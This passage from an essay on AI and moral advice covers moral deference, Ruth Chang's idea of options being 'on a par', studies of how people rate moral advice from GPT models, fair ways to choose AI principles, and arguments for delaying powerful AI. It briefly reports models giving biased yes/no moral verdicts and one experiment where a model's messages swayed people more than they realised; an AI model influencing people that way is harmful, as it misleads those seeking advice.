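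Paulina Sliwa doubts that anything is wrong with moral deference in itself. Some of the usual examples seem odd because the person deferring doesn't know something basic, such as that killing innocent people is wrong. Others involve questions so controversial that nobody could expect to find a reliable adviser. On Sliwa's view, this second problem would disappear if people knew that the machine was reliable.

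A language model can also give its reasons and answer objections. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of understanding when the two sides cooperate, rather than one simply deferring to the other. The woman could ask why caged hens differ from free-range ones, then try applying the explanation to pigs. But she could also just ask for a verdict every time. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's view that it is easier to use AI to act as if one were intelligent than to become more intelligent, and the same is probably true of moral wisdom.

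### When there is no answer to find yet

So far the machine has had a correct answer to give. Ruth Chang thinks that in some choices there isn't one until a person commits to an option. Chang (2025), in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, a workshop draft, applies this to AI. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Someone is choosing between a career in philosophy and one in computer science, and neither is better than the other.
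2. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one would make it the better choice.
3. It doesn't, so they aren't equally good.
4. But people can choose rationally between such careers, so the two are comparable.
5. So two options can be comparable without one being better or the two being equal. Chang calls such options *on a par*.

Chang argues that a person who can't say which of two careers is better need not be ignorant of the answer. In her example, someone tastes a jasmine tea and a rooibos and finds that neither tastes better to her. Making one slightly tastier would not decide it. The taster is the authority on how the teas taste to her, so there seems to be nothing left to find out. Chang also doesn't think that the word "better" is merely vague in such cases, because people can resolve vagueness by picking a precise meaning at random, and nobody should decide whether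 to place a child in foster care by tossing a coin.

Chang says that when options are on a par, a person can either *commit* to one or *drift* into it. A woman choosing between Tom, Dick and Harry may commit to a life with Harry. Her commitment gives that life a value it did not have before, and can make it true that Harry is best for her. If she drifts into living with him instead, he remains on a par with the others.

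A machine could predict a person's commitment perfectly and still not replace it, because the commitment adds value only if the person makes it. Chang gives the example of a hiring committee choosing between two candidates, one more productive and the other more creative. If the committee commits to productivity, the machine should give productivity more weight in later decisions. If the committee only pretends to commit, the machine will rank later candidates by a value the committee doesn't hold.

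Even if Chang is right, the machine could still discover which options are on a par and which are worse. Philosophers who reject parity can say that the two careers are incomparable, or that the tea case is too trivial to show anything about careers. Chang's view is also more convincing for choices about one's own life than for moral choices about other people. It is plausible that a woman can make Harry the best partner for her by committing to him, but much less plausible that a judge can make five years the right sentence for a stranger by committing to severity. Chang says that tossing a coin is no way to choose a sentence, but a defendant whose sentence depends on which judge he gets may find it almost as arbitrary as a coin toss.

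### Does it matter who answers?

Laas suggests that some answers persuade people less when they come from a machine. If ChatGPT writes that the meaning of life is pleasure, it is producing words from patterns in its training data. The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus, giving the same answer, draws on the experience of a being like the reader, so she has some hope that it will help her live happily too.

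Laas then asks what difference the source makes if the answer satisfies the person who asked. He answers that people want understanding as well as solutions. Understanding lets them connect an answer to what they already know, and it makes responsibility possible. If AI found a cancer drug and nobody understood how it worked, there would be nobody to turn to when something went wrong.

Epicurus's experience is evidence, because he had tried living as he recommended. A language model has processed reports from many thousands of people who tried different ways of living. If its answer reflects those reports accurately, it may draw on more experience than Epicurus had, although none of it is the model's own, so its lack of a life is a weaker reason to reject its answer. Experience may matter more for understanding the answer. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* criticises Hills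 for leaving out the importance of first-person experience. Someone who has nursed a dying parent may understand what is wrong with abandoning the old in a way no explanation would have taught her.

### How people receive machine advice

People often rate moral advice from a machine highly, at least when they don't know where it came from. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults compared moral evaluations by GPT-4 with ones by university students and rated GPT-4's more highly.

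*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) made a harder comparison, between advice from GPT-4o and advice by Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who writes *The Ethicist*, a column in the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Their ratings of nuance did not differ significantly.

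Most people are not experts on ethics, so they may have missed flaws in the advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) therefore included a panel of academics and clergy. In its pilot study of 187 people, participants who compared advice by GPT-4 and Appiah without knowing the source chose GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

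The main experiment had 642 participants in three groups:

| What participants saw | Share of choices favouring the human |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemmas | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 53.2% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 46.3% |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that people become less averse to machine advice once they see how good it is. But the first comparison is less clear than it looks because the groups answered different questions. The researchers asked the first group whom they would rather get advice from, and the other groups which piece of advice was more useful. A person might find a chatbot's letter more useful and still prefer to ask a human. The second and third groups differed only in whether they knew the sources, which changed the result by about seven percentage points.

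*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), by researchers from Google DeepMind and European universities, examined whether people believe an answer came from a person or a machine. The researchers collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two models in the older GPT-3.5 family. Another 230 participants then guessed whether a person or a machine had written each answer, earning a small bonus for each correct guess, and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly 64 per cent of the time when the machine's answers came from the earlier model and 71 per cent when they came from the later one. Accuracy fell below 60 per cent when the researchers had a model shorten the earlier model's answers and add typing errors.

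Participants agreed more with the human answers on questions with no moral stakes, but more with the AI's on the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to save five others. Regardless of who wrote an answer, they tended to agree with it less if they believed the AI wrote it. That belief may not have caused the disagreement, since disliking an answer may lead someone to conclude that a machine wrote it.

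The preference for the AI's answers to difficult dilemmas was significant only for the newer model. That model was less willing than the human respondents to sacrifice one person for several, and participants often rejected such sacrifices too. Garcia and colleagues counted agreement with the verdict as well as with the reasoning, so participants may have favoured the model partly because they already agreed with its verdict.

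High ratings therefore don't show that advice is right, just as matching the crowd's verdicts didn't show that Delphi was right. In an email that Knowledge at Wharton describes, Appiah himself said GPT-4 succeeded because it was persuasive and had found a "cultural average". *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes a similar argument about style in response to Aharoni and colleagues.

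Other research has found faults that a reader of a single answer would be unlikely to notice. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models showed a bias towards "yes" or "no" that people did not. A model biased towards "no" might say it both to someone who asks whether to report a colleague and to someone who asks whether to keep quiet about him. Each might find the answer convincing, even though the advice is opposite. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* reports that in one experiment a model's messages influenced people more than they realised.

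These experiments also provide little evidence about whether AI could get people to agree with each other, because advice can receive a high average rating even when people on opposite sides of a dispute keep their own views.

### Deciding without agreement

People often have to decide what to do while they still disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that gave medical advice based on what it learned from an ethicist's judgments about cases. It needed one definite answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Whoever builds such a program has to choose which ethicist it learns from, and patients bear the consequences of that choice.

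Gabriel thinks that this problem would remain even if someone became very confident that they had found the true moral theory. He follows John Rawls, who held that reasonable people will continue to disagree about how to live despite evidence and argument. Designers who built the theory into powerful AI would impose it on everyone else, which could lead to domination. Giving each moral theory a probability would not help, because other people could reasonably assign different probabilities.

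Gabriel discusses three fair ways to choose principles for AI instead:

- *Overlapping consensus:* people agree on principles for different reasons. Some support human rights because they think life is sacred, others because rights promote welfare.
- *The veil of ignorance:* people ask what principles they would choose if they did not know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and might insist on human control. They might also want it to bring the greatest benefit to the worst off.
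- *Social choice:* people combine their views, for example by voting.

People agree much more about rights not to be harmed than about rights to goods and services, so they may agree on some things AI must not do without agreeing on what it should do. A survey of 84 documents on AI ethics found that they converged on principles such as fairness and transparency but differed over what these meant.

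Voting can fail to produce a winner at all. Suppose three equal groups of citizens disagree about which patients a hospital's AI system should put first:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Whoever benefits most | The sickest | Whoever came first |
| Group 2 | The sickest | Whoever came first | Whoever benefits most |
| Group 3 | Whoever came first | Whoever benefits most | The sickest |

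Two of the three groups would put those who benefit most ahead of the sickest, and two would put the sickest ahead of those who came first. But two would also put those who came first ahead of those who benefit most. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings violates at least one of several conditions that seem mild.

Fair procedures also rest on normative premises. Gabriel starts from the premise that people are free and equal, which someone who thinks priests should rule will reject. He can reply that this premise is much less controversial than a complete moral theory. But these procedures, like Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what humans would agree they want, protect animals only if people choose to protect them. If the reliable machine's answer was that caging hens is wrong, citizens would have an excellent reason to vote against the practice. On Gabriel's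 view, though, the machine's owners would not be entitled to overrule citizens who voted to allow it.

### Should people wait until they know?

Some people draw a more drastic conclusion from moral ignorance:

1. Nobody knows which goals powerful AI ought to have.
2. Powerful AI would pursue some goals, and even a small mistake in them could lead to a moral catastrophe.
3. *Bridge premise:* If a technology could cause a moral catastrophe, people ought not to build it until they know which goals it ought to have.
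4. So people ought not to build powerful AI yet.

This argument applies even if machines do what people intend. An atomic bomb does what its operators intend, but that doesn't make it right to drop one. The argument is valid, and since it includes a normative premise, the is–ought gap is no objection to it.

The first premise is true only if it means that nobody knows which goals are *best*. Carlsmith points out that people already know some goals are terrible, and that this may be enough to avoid a catastrophe. Gabriel distinguishes minimal alignment, which ties AI to some plausible set of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from trying to give it the best possible values. Moral ignorance rules out giving AI the best values for now, but it doesn't obviously rule out minimal alignment. Developers might also build systems with narrow tasks, or systems whose goals people can correct. Defenders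 of the argument can reply that a very powerful system might make a moral mistake that nobody could reverse. They can add that a plausible set of values could contain such a mistake, since many past societies had values that seemed plausible to them.

The bridge premise is too strict. Governments can cause catastrophes too, and nobody thinks people should have waited for the true moral theory before forming a government. Not building AI is also a choice with moral consequences. If advanced AI would cure diseases, people would die because of the wait, and people are as uncertain about how to weigh those deaths against the risks as they are about the right goals.

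A more careful version of the argument is that people should wait because they can end a delay but may not be able to undo a catastrophe. This is a serious argument, but its strength depends on what waiting would achieve. Suppose building powerful AI now carries a one in ten chance of a permanent moral catastrophe. If twenty years of moral philosophy would halve that chance, waiting might be worth losing a great deal of medicine that AI could have provided. But philosophers might still disagree after twenty years, and the chance might still be one in ten. A ban that lasted until someone had solved moral philosophy might never end. Work on making systems safe and correctable might reduce the risk sooner, which would be a reason to tie the end of a delay to progress on that work instead.

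Another argument for delay is that a powerful system that does whatever its operators want could let a few people decide how everyone else lives, perhaps permanently. This would be dangerous even if everyone knew the right goals, because the operators could ignore them.
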